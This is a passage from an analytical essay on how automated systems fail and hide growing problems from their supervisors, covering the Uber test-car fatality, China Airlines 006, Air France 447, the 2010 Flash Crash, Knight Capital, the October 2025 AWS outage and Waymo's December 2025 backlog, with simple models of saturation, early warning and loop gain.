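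The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its type. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle was to continue along its lane. An object of unknown type, labelled "other", had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Each time the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's previous positions. One position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

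| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
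| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This was an unanticipated requirement in Rushby's sense, although the need was fairly obvious. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, notes that Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom they encountered regularly during testing.

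At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking couldn't prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

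The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police calculated that it could slow by 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. With immediate full braking, the SUV would have stopped just short of Herzberg or, allowing for the time brakes take to build up force, hit her at a much lower speed. After the delay, even full braking would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 36. Macrae reports that, by another police calculation, Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 feet further to be clear of the car.

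The operator could have overridden the system at any time by touching the brake or the steering wheel. She was looking down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for cutting the number of operators per car from two to one.

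The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving and didn't fully replace what it did. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

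### Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes

In August 2026 the news site Electrek reported two deaths that may belong with these cases, though there is much less public evidence about them. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* concerns a 2020 Model 3 that was standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on the evening of 6 October 2025. A truck tried to avoid the car but clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, and the car's 43-year-old driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes the death of another 2020 Model 3 driver after a pickup hit the car from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, at about 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025.

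US rules require carmakers to report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. In both cases Tesla told the regulator that the system was "Verified Engaged" and that the car's speed was 0 mph. Electrek inferred which reports matched the crashes by comparing details such as the place, car model and time. For the Florida crash, the times agree to within minutes.

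Tesla withheld its description of what happened, the software version, and whether the system was meant to operate on that road, calling these confidential business information. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving. Electrek notes that Tesla holds data from the Florida car that could show why it stopped. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch regulator that approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

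Nobody outside Tesla can therefore say what stopped either car. Electrek suggests phantom braking, in which the system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. That would be the simplest case of automation acting on a wrong picture of the world, since braking would have been correct if the obstacle were real. But Electrek acknowledges that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in place. In that case the system's picture of the road may have been accurate, and the defect would be that it treated standing still in a 65 mph lane as safe.

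On either explanation, the last person able to prevent the collision may have been the driver behind, who was not supervising any automated system. For example, a hypothetical truck travelling at 65 mph needs about 128 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and it then brakes at 5 m/s². If the driver first recognises the stationary car at 100 metres, only swerving could prevent a collision.

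An engaged system is not necessarily the cause of a crash. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reports that Tesla gave the same "verified engaged" status to a Model 3 that crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, in May 2026. The status alone doesn't show whether the software or the driver was controlling the speed. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that federal investigators confirmed a driver override in another fatal crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three deaths that November, but it covers all fatal crashes with the system engaged, a much broader group than cars stopped in a lane. Two similar deaths in one month justify an investigation, but they don't establish a common defect.

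### One general risk or separate design errors?

Dekker and Woods see accidents like the MAX crashes as instances of one risk, automation that is wrong, strong and silent. They complain that developers fix only the subsystem involved in each case and learn little that would help with the next. They want every developer of strong, silent, difficult-to-direct automation to treat its misbehaviour as a top-level failure in its own right when analysing risks and testing.

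They also anticipate the obvious reply that these were basic design errors with standard engineering solutions. MCAS depended on one sensor, for example, though engineers have long known to use two or three. On both accident flights, the left and right sensors disagreed by more than 20 degrees. Software that compared them could not have determined which was right, but it could have switched MCAS off, and the crews could have flown without it.

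A second sensor would have helped much less in the other two cases. An identical rotation sensor on Schiaparelli would have undergone the same swinging and probably saturated too, which would have been a common-mode failure. Uber's car already had lidar, radar and eleven cameras, and its system reported no sensor failure; the error arose in how the software processed good data.

Those accidents had simple fixes, such as rejecting impossible altitudes or keeping an object's previous positions when its label changes. Uber made the second change after the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate, for the scenario that prompted the changes. It supports the view that Uber could have prevented this accident by ordinary means, but it gives little indication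 of how the car would have handled a different misreading.

Boeing announced that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to an erroneous reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. The first change makes a wrong picture less likely. The other two limit the damage if the picture is wrong anyway, for instance because both sensors have failed in the same way. Boeing would have had little reason to make those two changes if it believed the problem was only a missing sensor.

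Uber's case also shows why a list of technical fixes can be too narrow. Macrae analysed 48 reports and other documents on the crash and traced it to the organisation as well as the software. Uber had no formal safety plan, could put new software on public roads without the software passing a defined set of track tests, and gave operators no power to halt testing over a safety concern. Dekker and Woods similarly note that, with MCAS, engineers counted only the control software as "the system" and left out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening. This allowed many people to claim that the automation had not failed.

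The general claim also has weaknesses. All three adjectives fit MCAS, but Uber's car was hardly strong, since it did too little and its operator could overrule it by touching the brake. Schiaparelli had no supervisor to keep informed. The three cases share the "wrong" part, but if any gap between a machine's model and the world counts, the category includes a large share of all control failures and predicts little about any of them. Dekker and Woods examine only the two MAX accidents in detail, and cases chosen because they ended in disaster cannot show how often literal-minded automation causes harm or how often a supervisor quietly corrects it.

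Their argument is more convincing as advice to designers than as a theory of accidents. Unlike a fix for a known fault, a limit on authority also protects against bad inputs that nobody has thought of, because it works whatever caused the wrong estimate. But no limit can reduce an action that a system can take only once and in full, like releasing a parachute, so the software has to test its picture of the world before it acts.

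## Automatic compensation that hides a growing problem

Automation can assess a situation correctly and respond correctly, yet still leave its supervisor in trouble. Most controllers are designed to cancel disturbances. When a side wind or a weakening engine pushes a system off target, the controller pushes back, and the supervisor sees a system on target. If the disturbance keeps growing, so does the correction, until the controller reaches its limit, which engineers call saturation. Any further disturbance then pushes the system off target, and the supervisor has to deal with a problem that has been building for some time.

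David Woods calls this pattern decompensation. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, he and Branlat define it as a system exhausting its capacity to adapt as challenges cascade. The system can be a team or a machine. In *On Being Prepared to Be Surprised*, an interview by Shorrock, Woods says that people who adapt successfully hide how hard the work has become, even from themselves.

### A hundred normal minutes

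Consider an invented system whose deviation from target, y, doubles every 2 seconds if nothing corrects it:

dy/dt = a·y + d − u,  with u ≤ U

Here d is the disturbance, u is the controller's correction, U is the largest correction it can make, and a is the growth rate, about 0.35 per second. The disturbance starts at zero and grows by 1% of U every minute. The controller keeps adjusting u until y returns to zero, so u rises with d. An instrument that displays only y shows a flat line for 100 minutes.

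At minute 100 the controller saturates. The disturbance keeps rising but the correction can't, so y starts to double. Suppose harm occurs at y = U/a, the largest deviation that full correction could hold if there were no disturbance. According to the equation, y reaches 10% of that value about 15 seconds after saturation. An alarm on the output, set at 10%, then leaves 6.6 seconds before harm, as in the earlier example with the same doubling time. An alarm on the controller's effort, set at 70% of U, sounds at minute 70 and leaves 30 minutes.

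The late alarm is a bigger problem than its 6.6 seconds alone would be, because no more of the same correction is available. To recover, the supervisor needs another control or a way to remove the disturbance.

Even the 30 minutes is a best case. If y ever exceeds (U − d)/a, it will keep growing under full correction, and this controller can't bring it back. That threshold gets closer to zero every minute, even while y stays at zero.

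| Minute | Controller's effort | Deviation on display | Largest recoverable deviation, as a share of the harmful value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| 70 | 70% | 0 | 30% |
| 95 | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

A gust that suddenly pushes y to 10% of the harmful value is recoverable at minute 89 but not at minute 91. The display looks the same in both minutes until the gust arrives.

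Supervisors also get less warning if the disturbance accelerates. A disturbance that doubles every 10 minutes takes about 5 minutes to go from 70% to 100% of the controller's authority. A supervisor therefore needs to know how fast the controller's effort is rising as well as how high it is.

### China Airlines flight 006

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985 with 274 people aboard. Nearly ten hours into the flight, at 41,000 feet and about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco, turbulence made the airspeed fluctuate. The automatic throttles reduced power and then restored it. Three engines responded, but the fourth, the outer engine on the right wing, stayed near idle and flamed out about 90 seconds later.

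The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right and tended to roll the aircraft the same way. Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot had no control of the rudder in cruise. It used the ailerons and spoilers on the wings instead, which also turned the pilots' control wheels to the left. It could turn them at most 22.9 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
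| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The captain was watching the airspeed, which fell from 251 knots to 221 in about two minutes. The autopilot was adding to the loss of speed by holding the aircraft straight with the ailerons alone, which made it slip sideways and increased drag. The lower speed in turn made the ailerons less effective.

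At about 10:14:30 the captain took the autopilot out of altitude hold and used it to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so at 10:14:50 he switched the autopilot off to lower the nose faster by hand. He knew the aircraft was banking but apparently not by how much. Over the next 3 to 4 seconds the wheel returned to the centre, which removed the correction that had been slowing the roll. The recorder then shows the wheel turned as far as 59 degrees to the right, the wrong way, before it swung back to the left.

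The aircraft rolled through a full circle with its nose as much as 68 degrees below the horizon and lost 10,310 feet in 33 seconds. It had entered cloud, and when the pilots saw the horizon line standing vertical on their attitude indicators, they believed the instruments had failed. The NTSB found that the indicators were working and the pilots were disoriented. The captain regained control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. Forces of up to about five times gravity had torn off large parts of the horizontal tail. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

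For almost three minutes after the engine failed to respond, the instruments the captain relied on for attitude showed little wrong. The bank stayed within a few degrees of level and the heading drifted by about 4 degrees. Only the airspeed and the control wheel showed that he was losing control of the aircraft. The wheel wasn't part of his usual instrument scan, and his hands were not on it.

An alarm set at 70% of the autopilot's authority, or 16 degrees of wheel, would have sounded by 10:13:10. That is 33 seconds before saturation and 100 seconds before the captain took over. An alarm at 30 degrees of bank would have sounded less than 17 seconds before he took over, when the roll was already speeding up.

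### An inattentive captain or a silent autopilot?

The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It considered the time available more than enough. Boeing's training manual told pilots who lost an engine to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disengage the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. The same engine had lost power on two flights in the preceding four days, and both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight.

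But the NTSB also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) puts this masking at the centre of his explanation. He asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the aircraft to the first officer instead of the autopilot. A human pilot holding more and more left wheel would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", whereas the autopilot made the same corrections without reporting them.

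Norman supports this with a pilot's report from 1987. A three-engined aircraft was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot was correcting for the growing imbalance without drawing the crew's attention to it. The captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right only after the flight engineer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge. By the time the crew switched off the autopilot, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and it began to roll.

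In both cases the information was in the cockpit, because the autopilot physically moves the wheel, but Norman objects that nothing drew anyone's attention to it. His account explains more than the NTSB's finding. The captain had more than 15,000 hours of experience and had practised engine failures repeatedly in a simulator, so a lack of skill or knowledge doesn't explain well why he didn't apply rudder. The earlier flights show that crews could handle the engine failure, though the NTSB doesn't report how close their autopilots came to the limit.

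Bainbridge (1983) had given process engineers a similar warning a few years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting it, so the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. She wanted the automation to monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements. She also argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and that engineers should not copy the human ability to degrade gracefully, because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

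In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, a lecture to control engineers, Woods seems to recommend the opposite. He argues that every system meets surprises at its limits and survives only if it can stretch there. He complains that developers have played down sudden collapse at those limits because they expect the next advance in AI or control theory to remove it. The two positions conflict only if supervisors can't see the stretching. An autopilot that reported its growing effort would satisfy Bainbridge's main concern and still keep the aircraft level. Giving a controller more authority would not satisfy that concern by itself. In the invented example, doubling U postpones saturation to minute 200, but the output alarm still stays silent until the last few seconds.

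An alarm could warn supervisors when a controller's effort is high, but Norman recognised that cockpits and control rooms already had too many alarms, many of them unreliable. Each was triggered when one instrument crossed one threshold. An effort alarm that worked this way could sound in an ordinary gust, when a controller may briefly use 70% of its authority. Requiring the effort to stay high for, say, 10 seconds would prevent many of these false alarms, and on flight 006 it would still have left about 90 seconds before the captain took over. Norman preferred continual, natural feedback like the talk between crew members, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it.

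It is hard to tell how often autopilots conceal a serious problem. The Flight Safety Foundation examined 64 losses of control that involved a stall and found that the autopilot was flying in 12 of them. Those 12 accidents killed 336 people. An autopilot was also flying American Eagle flight 4184 in 1994 when, according to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, the aircraft rolled without command after holding in icing conditions. Some of these cases may not have involved decompensation, and successful compensation is rarely reported.

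### Control handed back without preparation

Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Pilots have no such period when an autopilot disconnects, whether it has reached the limit of the correction it can apply or has lost the information it needs.

Air France flight 447 is the best-known example of the second kind. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the captain had left two co-pilots at the controls. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust did too, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection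 against stalling.

The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. In that time the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees and put the aircraft into a climb it couldn't sustain. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot again pulled the nose up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. A different alert had sounded for 34 of those 46 seconds, and the BEA thinks the crew may not have registered the stall warning. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people aboard.

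The aircraft was flying steadily when the autopilot disconnected, and the autopilot had not been hiding a growing disturbance in this case. Even so, within a minute the crew took the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which it can fly. Pilots in simulators know that something is about to go wrong, and Woods warned in the interview with Shorrock that a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in the air.

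Geiselman, Johnson and colleagues, pilots and human-factors researchers who studied this accident and another from 2009, want autopilots to hand over control the way crew members do. As reported in *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), they propose that the autopilot should give a warning before it disconnects and that the pilot should acknowledge taking control. This would have been easier on flight 006, where the autopilot's margin shrank over a minute, than on flight 447, where the airspeed readings failed with little or no notice. On flight 447, the automation could have delayed the handover only if it could keep flying safely without those readings, for example by holding the nose angle and thrust steady for a while.

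### Slower recovery as an early warning

An observer who cannot see a controller's effort may still find a warning in the output. Near some tipping points, the forces that return a system to normal grow weaker, so it recovers more slowly from every small knock. This is critical slowing down, and a simple model shows how to measure it. Let x be a small deviation that shrinks at a recovery rate k while random noise of strength s keeps disturbing it:

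dx = −k·x·dt + s·dW

The term dW stands for independent random kicks that average zero and have variance dt. In each short interval dt, recovery reduces the average of x² by 2k·x²·dt and the kicks add s²·dt. The two effects balance when

variance = s²/2k

The autocorrelation measures how closely the present value of x is related to its value a time t later. The kicks in between average zero, so x decays on average to e^(−kt) times its present value, and the autocorrelation is e^(−kt). If k falls from 1 to 0.25 per second, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation over one second rises from 0.37 to 0.78.

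How early this happens depends on the type of tipping point. In a common type, called a fold, a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. The simplest equation for a fold is dx/dt = μ − x², where μ is the distance left to the tipping point. The stable state is x = √μ, and small deviations from it shrink at a rate k = 2√μ. When three-quarters of the distance has gone, k has only halved and the variance of the deviations has only doubled.

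A doubling of the variance is hard to detect in a short record. If the system recovers from disturbances at rate k, a variance estimate from a record of length T has a typical relative error of about √(2/(kT)), provided T is much longer than 1/k. Suppose a hypothetical system has k = 0.1 per second, and an alarm sounds when the variance over a 200-second window is 50% above normal. The typical error is 32%, so chance alone produces roughly one false alarm an hour. Even after the true variance has doubled, the alarm fails to sound in about three windows out of ten, because slower recovery also makes the estimate less certain. Windows of 20 minutes would nearly eliminate the false alarms, but they help only if the system takes much longer than 20 minutes to reach the tipping point.

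Stronger noise also raises the variance, so a patch of turbulence can look like an approaching collapse. The autocorrelation in this model does not depend on the noise strength s, so it is a useful cross-check. It can still mislead if the kicks are not independent, for example when one gust runs into the next.

Some collapses come without such warning. A sudden shock can push a system past its limit while k is still normal. On flight 447, for example, blocked probes disabled the autopilot without any prior weakening of the aircraft's stability. Saturation also gives little warning. In the hundred-minute example, the controller responds as strongly to a small deviation at 90% effort as at 10%, so k stays constant until the controller reaches its limit and then changes abruptly. The variance would rise only near the end, when random kicks started to require more correction than the controller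 had left. A switch between software modes can change a system's stability just as abruptly.

Flight 006's ailerons did lose some force gradually, but the change was too fast to measure reliably. Aileron force varies roughly with the square of airspeed, so it was about 22% lower at 221 knots than at 251. If the recovery rate fell in proportion, the variance of the bank angle would have risen by 29%. With an assumed recovery rate of 0.5 per second, an estimate from two minutes of data would have a typical error of 18%, before allowing for turbulence. In the first of those two minutes, the control wheel went from 7 degrees to its limit.

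## Failures that spread between automated systems

The autopilot on flight 006 worked alone. Many automated systems work alongside others, and problems can spread between them in two ways. In feedback, each system responds correctly to the others, which makes them respond more strongly. In common-mode failure, many copies of one design meet the same condition and fail together, even if they never exchange messages.

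### Loop gain

Suppose two online shops sell the same out-of-print book, and each has a program that resets its price once a day. The first shop's program undercuts the second shop by charging 0.99 times its price. The second shop has better reviews, so its program charges 1.2 times the first shop's price. Neither rule is foolish on its own, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188 each day. After 40 days, a $20 book costs nearly $20,000.

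That factor is the loop gain, the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size at the start. When the loop runs through several systems, their gains multiply:

g = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ

A disturbance of size 1 comes back as g, then g², then g³. If the effects add up, as they do when every round brings more orders or more messages, the total for a gain below 1 is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

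A gain of 0.5 doubles the original disturbance, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1 or more, the disturbance grows until something runs out, such as buyers or computing capacity.

An engineer can't find the loop gain by testing one system. The undercutting program, for example, has a gain of 0.99 and looks stable by itself. The time a supervisor has to respond depends on the speed of the loop as well as its gain, because the disturbance doubles every ln 2/ln g rounds, where g is the loop gain. For the two shops, that is about four rounds, or four days. If the programs reset their prices every 10 milliseconds, the disturbance would double in about 40 milliseconds.

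Other feedback loops counteract a disturbance, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. Losing one of these loops can do as much damage as adding one that amplifies disturbances.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices plunged on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered most of the loss within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the final report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), begins its account with a fund company's decision to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company could have arranged a single block trade or managed the sale manually, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It chose a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous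 minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have been buying, begin to sell as well; the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
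| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program completes the sale |

High-frequency traders use fast programs that hold a position only briefly. As these programs passed contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the selling program sold faster. It was based on the usually reasonable assumption that high volume means there are many buyers.

In a simple model of this loop, each contract the program sells changes hands k times in the next minute. This adds k contracts to the volume, so the program sells 0.09k more. The gain is therefore 0.09k, which exceeds 1 when k is more than about 11. The report's figures don't give k, but in those 14 seconds the high-frequency traders made about 135 trades for every contract they kept, so very little of the volume came from anyone who wanted to own the contracts.

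The falling price created another feedback loop, as buyers withdrew and each further sale lowered the price more. By the time trading paused, waiting E-mini buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The company's sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours because it combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time.

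The trigger of the crash is less certain than the feedback loops. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. Either trigger could have caused the crash only if the market amplified it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a feedback loop that should have limited its orders was missing. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

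Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded as it sent these smaller orders, and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was full. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

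In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on eight servers to replace its old Power Peg code. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting in an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server and nobody checked, so the flag would activate the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a first sign of the problem, and the system had sent 97 of them by 9:30, when the market opened and the harm began. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

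When trading opened, the eighth server sent orders continuously, regardless of what had already been bought or sold. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. While they searched for the cause, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then ran Power Peg too.

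The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight's final positions totaled $6.65 billion, and at the average rate they built up, they would have passed the limit in under a second. Only an automatic check could have enforced it. A simple form of runtime assurance, comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, would have exposed the mismatch.

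Knight had also had an earlier failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept generating quotes from test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that the firm had not considered whether it could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems.

### Overloads that outlast their trigger

Feedback can also keep a system failing after the original cause has gone, which computer scientists call a metastable failure. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the framework.

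A hypothetical service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Its users' software resends any request not answered within 2 seconds, and the service processes both copies.

If the server freezes for one second, requests queue up, but no request waits 2 seconds and the queue soon clears. If it freezes for three seconds, the waiting requests pass the 2-second limit and the software sends them again. The extra copies lengthen the queue, so later requests also pass the limit and are sent again. Every request now arrives twice, for a total of 1,400 a second. The server can handle only 1,000, so the queue keeps growing by 400 a second after the freeze is over.

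| Base demand per second | Load when answers are fast | Load when answers are slow | After a three-second freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 800 | Recovers by itself |
| 700 | 700 | 1,400 | Stays overloaded |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 2,200 | Was overloaded already |

Once the overload begins, it lasts until base demand drops below 500, because two copies of every request then fit within the capacity of 1,000. When base demand is between 500 and 1,000, the service can run normally for months, but a single freeze could still make it collapse. An operator who sees a load of 70% can't tell from that figure that the service is at risk.

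Repairing the freeze doesn't help, because after five minutes about 120,000 requests are waiting. Even if demand fell to 400, the server would take another ten minutes to work through them. Discarding the waiting requests is much quicker. New requests then get fast answers, so the software stops sending duplicates and the server can handle the same 700 users again.

Metastable failures are fairly common in large computing services. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 cases from 11 organisations, drawn from public incident reports. It attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so these counts don't show how often such failures occur.

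### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a clear example from a later outage, which hit the company's data centres in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. The trouble began in DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. These services find it by looking up its network address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses.

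Amazon updated those DNS entries automatically. One program wrote plans listing the addresses to use, and three identical programs in separate locations installed them, so that updates would continue if one of the three failed. Before starting, each checked that its plan was newer than the one in place.

On 19 October one of these installers ran unusually slowly. While it worked, a second one installed a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow installer's check was out of date by then, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second installer then deleted that old plan while it was in use. This removed all the addresses for the database and left an inconsistent state that none of the three installers could repair. The conflict was possible because the system ran spare copies of the installer to protect against one failing.

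Engineers identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes and had restored the entries by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. But new virtual machines still wouldn't start. A management system holds a lease on each physical server, a claim that it must regularly renew using the database. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. Amazon's engineers call this "congestive collapse", and they had no established procedure for recovering from it.

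| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's addresses disappear |
| 2:25 a.m. | DNS works again; the lease system collapses under its backlog |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the lease system's machines |
| 5:28 a.m. | All leases are back |
| 6:21 a.m. | A backlog of network settings slows the next system in the chain |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic failover that is removing healthy capacity |
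| 1:50 p.m. | Virtual machines start normally again |

The lease system made no progress for 1 hour and 49 minutes after the trigger for its failure was gone. It recovered in 74 minutes once engineers cleared the queues and restricted new work.

Another loop began when new machines went into service before their network settings arrived. Automatic health checks failed on these machines even though they were working, so the checking system removed them, then put them back when they passed the next check. This switching overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays caused it to take whole locations out of use.

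Engineers have begun to look for metastable states before systems enter them. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model that can predict whether a system has such states. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing mathematics, simulation and emulated services to find the conditions in which a service becomes vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. Such models still depend on someone including the right feedback loop. Amazon had tested at scale, but after the outage it added tests of the lease system's recovery, which suggests that its earlier tests had not covered this case.

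### One cause across a whole fleet

Vehicles in a fleet can fail together without any feedback. In a hypothetical case, 15 remote operators support 600 driverless vehicles. Each operator handles one request a minute, so together they can handle 15 a minute. Each vehicle normally needs help about once an hour, which makes about 10 requests a minute, and the operators keep up despite some random variation. Then a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 600 vehicles request help at once, so the last one waits 40 minutes.

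The staffing was adequate for requests that arise independently. But a power cut can make every vehicle stop in the same minute, so the peak number of requests can't be estimated from past averages.

Forty minutes is also optimistic, because a vehicle that gets help may soon meet another dark signal. Suppose each vehicle drives for 10 minutes before it needs help again. The operators can still release only 15 a minute, so helping the whole fleet once takes 40 minutes, of which each vehicle spends 10 driving and 30 standing. About 450 vehicles are stationary at any moment until the power returns. Doubling the number of operators would still leave about 300 stationary.

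On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. They were reasonable for each car and had worked in smaller outages, and they caused trouble only when hundreds of cars requested them together.

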